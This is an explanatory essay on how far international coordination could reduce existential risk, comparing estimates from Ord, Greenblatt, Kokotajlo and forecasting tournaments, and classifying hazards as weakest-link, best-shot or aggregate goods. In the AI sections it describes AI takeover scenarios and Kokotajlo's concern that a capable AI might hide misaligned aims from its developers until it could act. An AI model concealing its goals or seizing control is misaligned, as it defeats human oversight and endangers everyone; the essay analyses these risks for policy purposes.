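# How far global coordination could lower existential risk, and whether unwilling states set the limit

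## What is being claimed when people say coordination could lower existential risk?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, and their effects would spread beyond the state that produced them. Many writers therefore hold that global coordination, meaning joint action by states to restrain dangerous activities or build protection, could greatly reduce the risk. Sceptics reply that some large states would refuse to take part, or would join and cheat.

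The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because a low estimate of existential risk may cover a year or a century, and may be based on a loose exchange of data or a world government. It may also be a forecast, or only an estimate of what the risk would be if states cooperated.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world with civilization intact but in a terrible form. An engineered pathogen could cause the first, extinction. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy and governance, such a pathogen would probably have to kill or sterilise nearly all its victims, spread extremely easily, and cause symptoms only after a delay, so that nobody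 responded in time.

Ord described the other two outcomes in an interview with Andy Fitch. His example of unrecoverable collapse is a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild and have to live as foragers. His unrecoverable dystopia is "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can escape it. Earlier totalitarian states did not last especially long, which the Global Priorities Project attributes mainly to succession problems and competition from freer, more successful states. A global regime would face no such competition.

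The condition of permanence excludes many terrible events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which also includes events with several million deaths. In one model that the Global Priorities Project cites, a nuclear exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years, yet some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand. Whether that war was an existential catastrophe would depend on what happened to them. The project's report also notes that many experts (as of 2017) thought a war between India and Pakistan was the most likely nuclear war, while a war between the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, plausibly carried more risk of extinction. An agreement that prevented the most likely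 nuclear war might therefore leave most of the existential risk in place.

Permanence also makes the category hard to apply. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that if the definition depends on what actually follows, someone living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. People can still judge the risk beforehand, because a high chance that such a takeover would last is enough to make it an existential risk. But they then have to estimate both the chance of the disaster and the chance of never recovering from it, and nobody has data on the latter.

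### Why a risk figure needs a period

"A one per cent risk" has no definite meaning until somebody says over how long. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work with a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per period. If the hazard is h each year and does not change, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

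1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the hazard to humanity from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimates, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* examines, cover the next hundred years, so comparing them with a yearly figure requires converting one of the two.

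The formula suits a danger that recurs every year. Nuclear war is the usual example, since there is some chance of it each year that states keep large arsenals. The yearly chance can vary. *Stable and Unstable Risks* contrasts the risk from asteroids, which is roughly the same from year to year, with the risk of a very large nuclear war, which rises and falls with geopolitics. When the risk varies, the calculation has to use a different hazard for each year. Coordination lowers a recurring risk only while the coordination lasts, so Ord's goal is "existential security", a condition in which risk is low and stays low.

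Other dangers come from a single transition. The leading case is the creation of the first superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build it could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems whose aims differ from those of humans permanently take control of humanity's future. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing "state risks" from "step" or "transition" risks. A state risk grows with the time spent exposed to it, while a step risk arises only when the transition begins and does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

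When states coordinate to hold down the hazard of nuclear war, they gain from every year they do so, whereas delaying superintelligence by a year may gain nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a "Russian roulette" model from the economist Chad Jones, in which each dangerous experiment carries its own fixed chance of disaster. Postponing an experiment does not by itself change that chance. Cancelling the experiment removes it, and making the experiment safer in the meantime would reduce it.

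Measuring risk over a fixed period can make a delay look like a lasting reduction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if they do. The risk by 2050 is 12 per cent. If a treaty delays the work so that the chance of arrival by 2050 falls to 30 per cent, the risk by 2050 falls to 6 per cent. But much of the other 6 per cent has only moved past 2050, unless people use the extra years to make the technology safer or never build it at all.

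Transition and recurring risks can overlap. Rendall and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence would also make nuclear war more likely while it lasted, by encouraging states to automate launch decisions and making them fear that the balance of power was shifting. An agreement that ended the race could therefore reduce both a transition risk and a recurring one.

### Four degrees of coordination

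"Coordination" covers arrangements that ask very different things of states. They run from the loosest to the tightest roughly as follows.

The least demanding form of coordination is sharing information. States exchange data and warnings, rehearse for emergencies together, and watch for new dangers, but each remains free to act as it likes. The Global Priorities Project proposed international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, arguing that existing plans dealt mostly with modest outbreaks and mostly within one country. It also favoured bodies that would watch for emerging technologies.

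An agreement among the few most capable states is more demanding. Governments accept limits on what they do, but only those that could soon cause the danger need to sign at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such an agreement, centred on the United States and China. The plan rests on the expectation that these two countries could draw in nearly all the others, and could either bring the remaining AI developers into the agreement or hold back their work enough that it posed no threat.

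A verified near-universal regime includes almost every state and gives each a way to check on the others, which arms controllers call verification. The usual precedent for near-universal membership is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. The Global Priorities Project notes that it came into force in 1989 and that nearly all states ratified it, although no central body could enforce it. Verification matters more where one secret project could undo everyone else's restraint, which is the worry about superintelligence.

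The tightest arrangement is a world government or, more generally, a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. On Bostrom's account, all of these would be able to solve global coordination problems. He does not assume that a singleton would be good, and Ord's world in chains would be a singleton too.

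A singleton can by definition stop a holdout, which separates it from even a near-universal regime. A holdout is a state that can affect the risk and stays outside the agreement, leaves it, or secretly breaks it. Any of the looser arrangements may have one, because under current international law states join agreements by consent. Somebody who says that coordination "of the right kind" would remove most existential risk may be answering the sceptic by defining the right kind as one that can stop holdouts. The hard part is then explaining how the world would get there.

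### Three quantities that people confuse

Once the period and the degree of coordination are fixed, there are still three different numbers that could be called "the risk with coordination". One is the risk if coordination works as intended, or the residual risk. Another is the risk if coordination fails. Both are conditional estimates, probabilities of catastrophe given that some assumption holds. The remaining number is the overall risk, which weights the two by how likely each case is:

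overall risk = (chance coordination works × risk if it works) + (chance it fails × risk if it fails)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk this century is 2 per cent if coordination works and 20 per cent if it fails, and that the chance of it working is 30 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20, which is 14.6 per cent. Two writers may agree on all of this, yet one quotes the 2 per cent and the other the 14.6 per cent. It would be a mistake to read the 2 per cent as a forecast, because it assumes that coordination works.

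A less obvious mistake is to judge progress by one of the conditional figures alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about risk once a catastrophe has occurred. A measure that mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes will make the average remaining catastrophe look worse, even while total risk falls. Something similar can happen with treaties. Suppose that bringing several reluctant states into an agreement doubles the chance that it works from 30 to 60 per cent, but also raises the risk when it works from 2 to 4 per cent, because the new members are less careful. If the risk when it fails stays at 20 per cent, the overall risk still drops from 14.6 to 10.4 per cent.

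The agreement also may not account for the whole gap between 2 and 20 per cent. Great powers that manage to agree were probably already on better terms and more cautious, which would have lowered the risk somewhat anyway. "Failure" could mean that talks never produced a treaty, that one party secretly broke the treaty from the first day, or that it broke down after thirty good years. There is no reason to expect the same risk in each case, so the 20 per cent has to be an average.

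### The sceptical argument

Sceptics need not dispute the low conditional figure. They can grant that the risk would be 2 per cent if every state behaved, and say that the chance of this is close to nothing, which leaves the overall risk close to 20. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The lowest levels of risk need restraint by every state capable of causing the catastrophe.
2. Some capable states will refuse to restrain themselves, or will agree and then cheat.
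3. The other states can neither compel them nor make up for what they do.

It follows that the lowest levels of risk are out of reach.

Much of this argument comes from writers on AI. The *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* itself warns that if only cautious actors stop, others will carry on towards superintelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, makes roughly the rest of the argument. No global authority can enforce an agreement on AI, and cheating may go unnoticed because developers can train systems covertly and copy the results. The temptation to cheat is greatest once others have held back, because the cheat then takes the lead alone. The Global Priorities Project gives a reason that also applies to other dangers. A country that reduces existential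 risk pays the full cost but receives only a small share of the benefit, so each country has a strong incentive to leave the work to others.

The argument is valid, provided that all three premises refer to the same states. A government that refuses to sign but could not cause the catastrophe does not count. The conclusion rules out only the lowest levels of risk. Even if 2 per cent is unattainable, an agreement without the holdouts might still reduce the risk from 20 per cent to 12. A sceptic who thinks only that some states will probably refuse can conclude only that the lowest levels are probably out of reach.

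Each premise can be tested. Whether every capable state must hold back depends on the danger. A single powerful actor may be able to divert an asteroid, but preventing nuclear war takes most or all nations. Whether some state will refuse or cheat can be judged from what governments stand to gain and how they acted under earlier treaties. Whether the others are helpless depends on how much pressure they could put on a holdout and what protection they could build without its help.

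## How low do existing estimates put the risk under coordination?

The best-known estimate of total existential risk comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17 per cent. Ord dates a catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, so emissions this century that made a later collapse unavoidable would count. He discussed most of his figures for individual hazards with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The rest appear in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

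| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
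| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The rows add up to about 19 per cent, which is close to one in six given how coarsely Ord rounds. AI and engineered pandemics account for about 13 of those points, so how far coordination could lower the total depends mostly on how far it could lower those two risks. Another 5 points come from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, where it is much harder to say what states would have to agree on.

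Ord gets the AI figure by multiplying two guesses, a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. An agreement could lower either probability.

Ord has something like a track record only for the natural hazards. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the true natural risk is almost certainly far lower. The same argument doesn't work for AI or engineered pathogens, which are too new.

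### What Ord assumes about the response

Ord's one-in-six estimate already allows for people responding to the risks. He expects near misses, and increasingly obvious signs of what AI and biotechnology can do, to alarm people into acting. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his best guess would be about one in three if people mostly carried on as they do now. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets. He expects humanity to remove one, and thinks it could "basically" remove both if it really got its act together.

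Ord gives no number for that last case. Taken literally, an empty gun means no risk, but this is inconsistent with his own table, where supervolcanoes and natural pandemics alone come to about 1 in 5,000. He also reports that none of the proposed ways of deflecting asteroids would work on one big enough to threaten extinction. A remaining risk of about 1 in 5,000 would still be hundreds of times lower than one in six.

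Global coordination would account for only part of the fall from one in three to one in six. Ord's "response" covers anything people might do, including technical research and regulation within one country, and some of that would happen without any treaty. He suggests that one in three might be the better headline figure, because it is roughly the risk that humanity could eliminate by all these means together. He does not say how much of that reduction would come from international agreements. He also concedes that "business as usual" is hard to define, which makes the one in three less firm than the one in six.

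Coordination might prevent war between great powers, which he thinks effectively contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of it must come through other hazards that such a war would make worse. If lasting peace among the great powers removed all of it and changed nothing else, the total would fall from about 17 per cent to a little under 16.

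Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought that none had moved very far. He judged that climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of warming to expect from a given amount of carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI.

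In the book, Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid visibly on its way. His talk gives some evidence against this. Covid produced some unity, but within a few months opinion split along national and political lines, and governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. However, researchers produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least two. Ord left his estimate for engineered pandemics unchanged. Anyone who had relied more than he did on governments learning from near misses should probably have raised theirs.

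### Estimates for AI

Estimates for AI tie the risk more closely to particular kinds of cooperation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes what people could do about AI takeover at five levels of political will:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It gains about ten years, during which developers invest heavily in safety and AI advances slowly and under control.
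- Plan B needs the United States government, which secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety.
- Plan C needs only the leading AI company to take the problem seriously. It uses a lead of two to nine months to work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and then quickly hands the work over to AI.
- Plan D is for a company that is mostly uninterested. A small team inside it, with limited computing power, tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
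- Plan E is for a world in which almost nobody is making an effort, so the main task is to create the political will that the other plans need.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. A treaty could account for only part of that 68-point difference. Moving from Plan E to Plan C requires a company to change its mind, Plan B requires one government to do so, and only the step from B to A depends on states acting together. Greenblatt (2025) names AI companies, the US government and China as the parties whose willingness matters, and finds it helpful to plan for the different situations somewhat separately. He thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, neither of which needs an international agreement.

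His overall forecast is much closer to the middle of the range. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), he gives about 35 per cent for takeover by misaligned AI and about 50 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong during AI development. The second figure includes the first and adds outcomes such as an authoritarian seizure of power by people who then do terrible things with it. His takeover figures therefore leave out about 15 percentage points of catastrophic risk, which a strong agreement might or might not reduce. The 7 per cent estimate under Plan A covers only takeover risk, not the whole existential risk from AI.

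Daniel Kokotajlo is less optimistic about a similar plan. His team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China, also called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on us.

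Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving so much risk in place are mostly technical. An AI system clever enough to understand its situation might hide that its aims differ from ours until it no longer needed to, so developers cannot simply test for the worst failures and fix them one at a time. They may also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and start training again with a different design. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in ten years, but thinks they plausibly could with the help of a very large number of fast AI researchers, provided that those systems are themselves trustworthy. If the problem remains unsolved, his team's plan allows the pause to continue.

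Both men have in mind roughly a decade of extra time, but one puts the risk at 7 per cent and the other at 15. Some of the difference may come from wording. "Total catastrophe" sounds wider than AI takeover, and Kokotajlo also worries about a few people gaining permanent power. It is also unclear whether "given Plan A" means that governments sign the deal or that the deal works as intended. If it means the latter, the 15 per cent covers only the risk that remains when the deal works, and the risk from its collapse would still have to be added.

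### A cautious lower bound

In the early 2020s, a contributor to the EA Forum estimated that better cooperation would prevent at least 1 in 20 catastrophes from AI and engineered pandemics. Ord's figures for the two hazards total about 13 per cent. One twentieth of that is about 0.7 percentage points, which falls within the contributor's own range of 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

The reasoning rests partly on how states might coordinate. They might use a UN Security Council resolution to set norms for AI development, backed by trade sanctions, and a treaty to monitor anyone capable of releasing an engineered pathogen. The rest is an analogy with the Cold War. The contributor guesses that about one in ten near misses with nuclear war would not have happened if the United States and the Soviet Union had committed to arms control earlier, and takes half that rate as a conservative minimum for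 the newer dangers.

This is thin support for a number, as the contributor more or less admits, claiming only about 60 per cent confidence that cooperation alone could remove a significant share of the risk. The benefit would be smaller if governments would cooperate anyway, without pressure, or if AI and biotechnology could not be monitored closely enough without badly damaging civil liberties. The analogy is also doubtful, because some of the Cold War's close calls came from false alarms, and limiting the number of warheads by treaty does not fix faulty warning systems.

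A lower bound is still useful to anyone who doubts the larger claims. A reduction of 0.7 percentage points is about seven times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war.

### Which figures can be compared

Surveys of forecasters usually ask how likely a catastrophe is overall, without specifying what governments do. The largest of these was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together experts on the risks and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

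| Who | Outcome and hazard | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Wiblin and colleagues | Existential catastrophe, all hazards | Next 100 years | Business as usual | About 1 in 3 |
| Ord, in Wiblin and colleagues | Existential catastrophe, all hazards | Next 100 years | The response he expects | 1 in 6 |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Transition to advanced AI | Strong international cooperation | 7% |
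| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Transition to advanced AI | Almost no effort | 75% |
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt | AI takeover | Course of AI development | None (overall forecast) | About 35% |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | Total catastrophe from AI | Transition to superintelligence | A US–China deal on his team's lines | About 15% |
| EA Forum contributor | Existential catastrophe from AI or engineered pandemics | Next 100 years | Better cooperation | At least 1 in 20 averted (0.5 to 1 point) |
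| Tournament experts | Human extinction, all hazards | By 2100 | None (overall forecast) | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction, all hazards | By 2100 | None (overall forecast) | 1% |

Comparisons are safest between two figures from the same person about the same outcome. Ord's estimate of the risk is half as high with the response he expects as without it. Greenblatt's estimate under strong cooperation is less than a tenth of his estimate under no effort, and a fifth of his overall forecast. Kokotajlo's seems to fall to a third or less, though he words the two outcomes differently.

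Comparing figures across rows is much more likely to mislead. Ord's 10 per cent for unaligned AI and Greenblatt's 7 per cent under Plan A have different baselines, so their similarity doesn't show that an international agreement would hardly help. Ord's figure is a forecast for a world in which there may be no superintelligence this century, while Greenblatt starts from 35 per cent. Dividing Ord's AI risk by Greenblatt's factor of five would lower it from 10 per cent to 2 and his total from about 17 per cent to about 9. This is only a rough guide, because Ord's 10 per cent already allows for some of the cooperation whose effect the factor of five is supposed to measure.

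The tournament's figures contradict Ord's less than they seem to, because they cover only extinction, while his also includes outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. But this difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 1 per cent and one in six.

Ord's AI estimate dates from 2020 and assumes a 50 per cent chance that anyone would build superhuman AI within a century. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028. Raising Ord's 50 per cent to 90, while keeping his 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if superhuman AI is built, would put the risk from AI alone at 18 per cent, which is more than his original total for all existential risks.

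### Reasons to distrust the numbers

All the figures for AI and engineered pandemics are personal judgements. Ord says this of his own estimates and does not think the evidence in his book would compel a reader to adopt them. He says each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too narrow, since it seems reasonable to be unsure by a factor of ten or more for some of these risks. It also finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner. An agreement on safety standards might help a good deal with the first kind but very little with the second.

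Nobody can check these judgements in the usual way, by seeing how often events given a 10 per cent chance occur. One can test how well a person forecasts other things and hope that the skill carries over. That counts somewhat in favour of the superforecasters, although predicting elections or wars a year ahead is very different from predicting the first superintelligence. Agreement between estimators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who write about existential risk read one another, and the 1-in-20 calculation starts from Ord's baseline.

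Ord still gives numbers because he thinks words would be worse. A "serious" risk could mean one in a million or one in ten, and readers would have to guess which he meant. A number at least lets people see where they disagree with him.

A more technical objection concerns how the largest risks come to people's attention. Suppose that someone estimates many dangers, each with some error, and concentrates on those that come out highest. Some will be at the top because they really are large, and others because the errors happened to push them up. On average the top estimates will be too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and an EA Forum analysis of June 2026 applies it to this subject under the title *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*

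A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the errors. Work in powers of ten, so that 1 in 10 is −1 and 1 in 10,000 is −4. Let m be the typical risk among the dangers considered, s the spread of the true risks around it, e the typical error of an estimate, and x the estimate itself. If both the risks and the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, the corrected estimate is

m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

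Suppose the typical danger carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the true risks are spread by one power of ten, and somebody estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10. If estimates are usually within a factor of about three, as Ord believes his are, e is 0.5 and the corrected risk is 1 in 40. With errors of one power of ten, the corrected risk is about 1 in 300, and with errors of two powers of ten, about 1 in 2,500.

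The weak point of the correction is m. The correction treats AI as one draw from a pool of mostly small dangers and pulls the estimate towards them. Somebody who thinks that building a more intelligent successor has little in common with asteroids or supervolcanoes will want a different pool. If the typical risk in that pool is 1 in 100 and errors are a factor of ten, the corrected figure is about 1 in 30. The curse also can't explain away an estimate that rests on specific arguments about AI, unless those arguments came from a search for something alarming.

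The curse also biases the estimates of risk under coordination, but downward. A strategist who compares several plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk is underestimated. If the baseline estimate is also too high, both errors exaggerate the benefit of adopting that plan.

Errors matter less if they affect both figures equally. If all of Greenblatt's estimates were ten times too high, Plan A would still cut the risk by the same proportion. But the most important uncertainty, how hard alignment is, affects the two figures differently. If alignment is easy, the risk is low even when companies race, and ten extra years add little. If it is too hard to solve in a decade, a ten-year delay also adds little, unless states keep extending it. The delay helps most if a few months would be too short to solve alignment but ten years would be enough. Greenblatt's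 68-point difference implies that he gives this middle case considerable weight.

### If the risk is very low to begin with

The amount of risk an agreement can remove depends on how much risk there is. If cooperation prevents 1 in 20 catastrophes, it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points when the risk starts at one in six, but by only 0.05 points when it starts at the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent.

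Some estimates are far lower than that. One of Ord's critics puts the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion each year. Over a century this comes to less than one in a billion, which is less than a millionth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The same critic argues that even extinction might not be existential, because another intelligent species would probably evolve in the billion years or so that the Earth remains habitable. That argument doesn't address how likely human extinction is, and it would not reassure most people who want to prevent it.

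A forecast can also be low because the forecaster expects governments to coordinate. If someone puts the risk at 1 per cent because they are sure states will restrain a dangerous technology once it frightens them, they might give a much higher figure for a world without that coordination. The tournament's medians don't show how many forecasters reasoned this way.

The most detailed case for a low baseline concerns engineered pandemics. Another critic of *The Precipice* breaks Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 into a series of conditions. A pathogen capable of extinction must be biologically possible. Somebody must have the technology to make it, and the wish and the means to produce and release it. Public health measures and medicine must then both fail. If humanity could recover from about 7,000 survivors, the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of the population, directly or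 indirectly. The deadliest known disease that passes readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills around 90 per cent of those it infects. Improving a pathogen in one respect can also weaken it in another. When researchers made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, none of the six animals that caught it that way died during the experiment.

Multiplying conditions can produce almost any answer. Five steps with an even chance each give about 3 per cent, which is nearly Ord's figure, while five steps at 20 per cent each give about 0.03 per cent. The steps are also not independent, since someone able to design such a pathogen might also design it to defeat vaccines and quarantine. Ord rates engineered pandemics as far riskier than natural ones mainly because a person might aim to kill everyone, which natural selection does not do. His figure also covers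 a collapse from which the survivors never recover, which would need fewer deaths than extinction.

The critic also claims that a successful public health response in a single country would probably prevent extinction, even if most other governments failed. If that is right, humanity could survive an engineered pandemic without every state's cooperation.

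## For which risks is one unwilling state enough to keep the danger alive?

Restraint by every state capable of causing a catastrophe matters more for some risks than for others. Sceptics of coordination take as their first premise that the lowest levels of risk require such restraint. But if a good public health response in one country could save humanity from an engineered pandemic, a government that refused to help would matter much less than they suppose. Economists who study public goods have a way of telling these kinds of risk apart.

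### Three kinds of public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for anyone else. Protection from an existential catastrophe is a public good for the whole world. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts such goods by how their supply depends on what each country does. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* describes a spectrum from goods that need every country's cooperation to goods that need only one country's effort.

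Call the countries' contributions x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and the amount of the good that everyone receives Q.

- With a weakest-link good, the country that does least sets the level: Q = min(x₁, …, xₙ).
- With a best-shot good, the country that does most sets the level: Q = max(x₁, …, xₙ).
- With an aggregate-effort good, all the contributions add up: Q = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

If three countries contribute 8, 5 and 0, the world receives 0 units of a weakest-link good, 8 of a best-shot good and 13 of an aggregate-effort good. The country that contributes nothing prevents the weakest-link good from being provided at all, makes no difference to the best-shot good, and reduces the aggregate-effort good only by its own share. The other two could make up that share by contributing more, but they could not provide the weakest-link good however much they contributed.

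*All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment comparing cases where the lowest contribution determined the result with cases where the sum did. Participants had to contribute enough to reach a threshold, and in some versions they did not know exactly where it lay. This uncertainty was particularly damaging in the lowest-contribution case, but it did not affect contributions when the sum determined the result. Non-binding pledges made success more likely in both cases, and more so in the lowest-contribution case. The results may not carry over to governments, but governments facing an existential risk would also be unsure how much restraint was enough.

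Best-shot goods can fail too. In Barrett's account, a country will probably supply such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. He gives the example of the polio vaccine, whose benefit to the United States alone justified developing it, and which the rest of the world then used. If only the combined benefit of several countries exceeds the cost, they have to share the cost, and a refusal to pay can matter.

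### How the main hazards fit

| Hazard | Closest kind of good | States that could keep the danger alive |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Best shot | None, unless a state obstructs the mission |
| Diseases targeted for eradication | Weakest link | Any state where the disease persists |
| Extreme climate change | Aggregate effort | The largest emitters |
| Nuclear war on an existential scale | Aggregate effort, with two states holding most of the total | The United States or Russia |
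| Engineered pandemics | Weakest link for prevention, partly best shot for survival | Any state with sufficiently capable laboratories |
| Unaligned AI | Weakest link among capable states | States able to build the most advanced systems |

One country with the right spacecraft could deflect an asteroid for everyone. It would probably have time to prepare, since the Global Priorities Project reported in 2017 that astronomers had found about 94 per cent of nearby asteroids at least 1 km across, and that NASA believed it had found all those of 10 km or more. Anomaly notes that leaders may still put off building a deflection system in the hope that another capable country will pay for it. To do more harm than refusing to pay, an unwilling state would have to interfere, for instance by attacking the spacecraft. But nobody could yet deflect the largest asteroids, even with every state's help.

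Eradicating a disease is the clearest weakest-link case, since polio that survives in one country can spread to all the others. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a case where the last country has no reason of its own to eliminate the disease, even though the world as a whole would gain. The other countries then have to offer it money or put pressure on it. Sometimes the last country is willing but too poor or too disordered to succeed, which is why Barrett suggests that a stable community of states is itself a collective good.

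An attempt to eradicate a disease may also fail even if every country takes part. Health workers gave up trying to eradicate yellow fever after scientists found that monkeys carried it. But a disease that persists in one country is seldom an existential threat. Other countries must keep vaccinating, which is expensive, but they can do so without that country's permission.

Climate change depends on the world's total emissions, so a state as small as Monaco can refuse to cut its own with almost no effect. If a state emits 30 per cent of the total and does nothing, the others can remove at most 70 per cent by cutting their own emissions to zero, and probably less, because polluting industries may move to the holdout. This arithmetic is less reliable near a tipping point, where one country's shortfall could decide whether the climate crosses it. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily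 coordinate countries if they know exactly where the threshold lies and would gain a great deal by avoiding it. When the gain is smaller relative to the cost, treaties typically fail.

Through geoengineering, one state can do much more good or harm than its share of emissions suggests. A single state could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which makes cooling something like a best-shot good. Other states might dislike the result and try to reverse it. The Global Priorities Project thinks that only one of the known direct dangers of this method could plausibly be existential. That danger is a rapid rise in temperatures if a very thick layer of particles suddenly stopped being replenished and nobody resumed within a few months.

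Judging by 2017 arsenals, deep cuts by the United States and Russia would remove most of the existential risk from nuclear war. The Global Priorities Project says that preventing nuclear war requires action by most or all nations, which is right for nuclear wars in general but too strong for those that could be existential. In some models, even 100 weapons would cool the planet enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though this may be pessimistic. The project thinks a war about ten times larger might threaten civilisation. In 2017 the United States and Russia had around 4,500 warheads each, together more than 90 per cent of the world's total. All the other nuclear states combined had fewer than about 1,000, so their disarmament would barely reduce the existential risk.

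Either of them could block this. An all-out exchange might be less likely if only one side had a large arsenal, but no government would feel safe disarming alone, so in practice if one refused, the other would too. Any other state whose arsenal grew to about a thousand warheads could also keep the danger alive.

### Engineered pandemics and AI

Some writers on existential risk treat both engineered pandemics and AI, which together account for most of Ord's estimate of total risk, as weakest-link cases. The argument for pandemics starts from contagion. *The Corona-Pandemic* notes that if one country relaxes its Covid controls and provokes an outbreak, all the others suffer. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of SARS, which spread around the world within weeks after the Chinese authorities kept the first outbreak secret. He classes defence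 against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in any country would endanger every other.

A release is only the first step towards an existential catastrophe. Barrett expects governments that cannot rely on each other's prevention to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. He presents this shift as a failure of incentives, but limiting the damage also protects people without the unwilling state's consent. Designing a vaccine is a best-shot good, meaning that one successful effort is enough. The survival of the species is also a best-shot good to some extent, because humanity goes extinct only if every population dies out.

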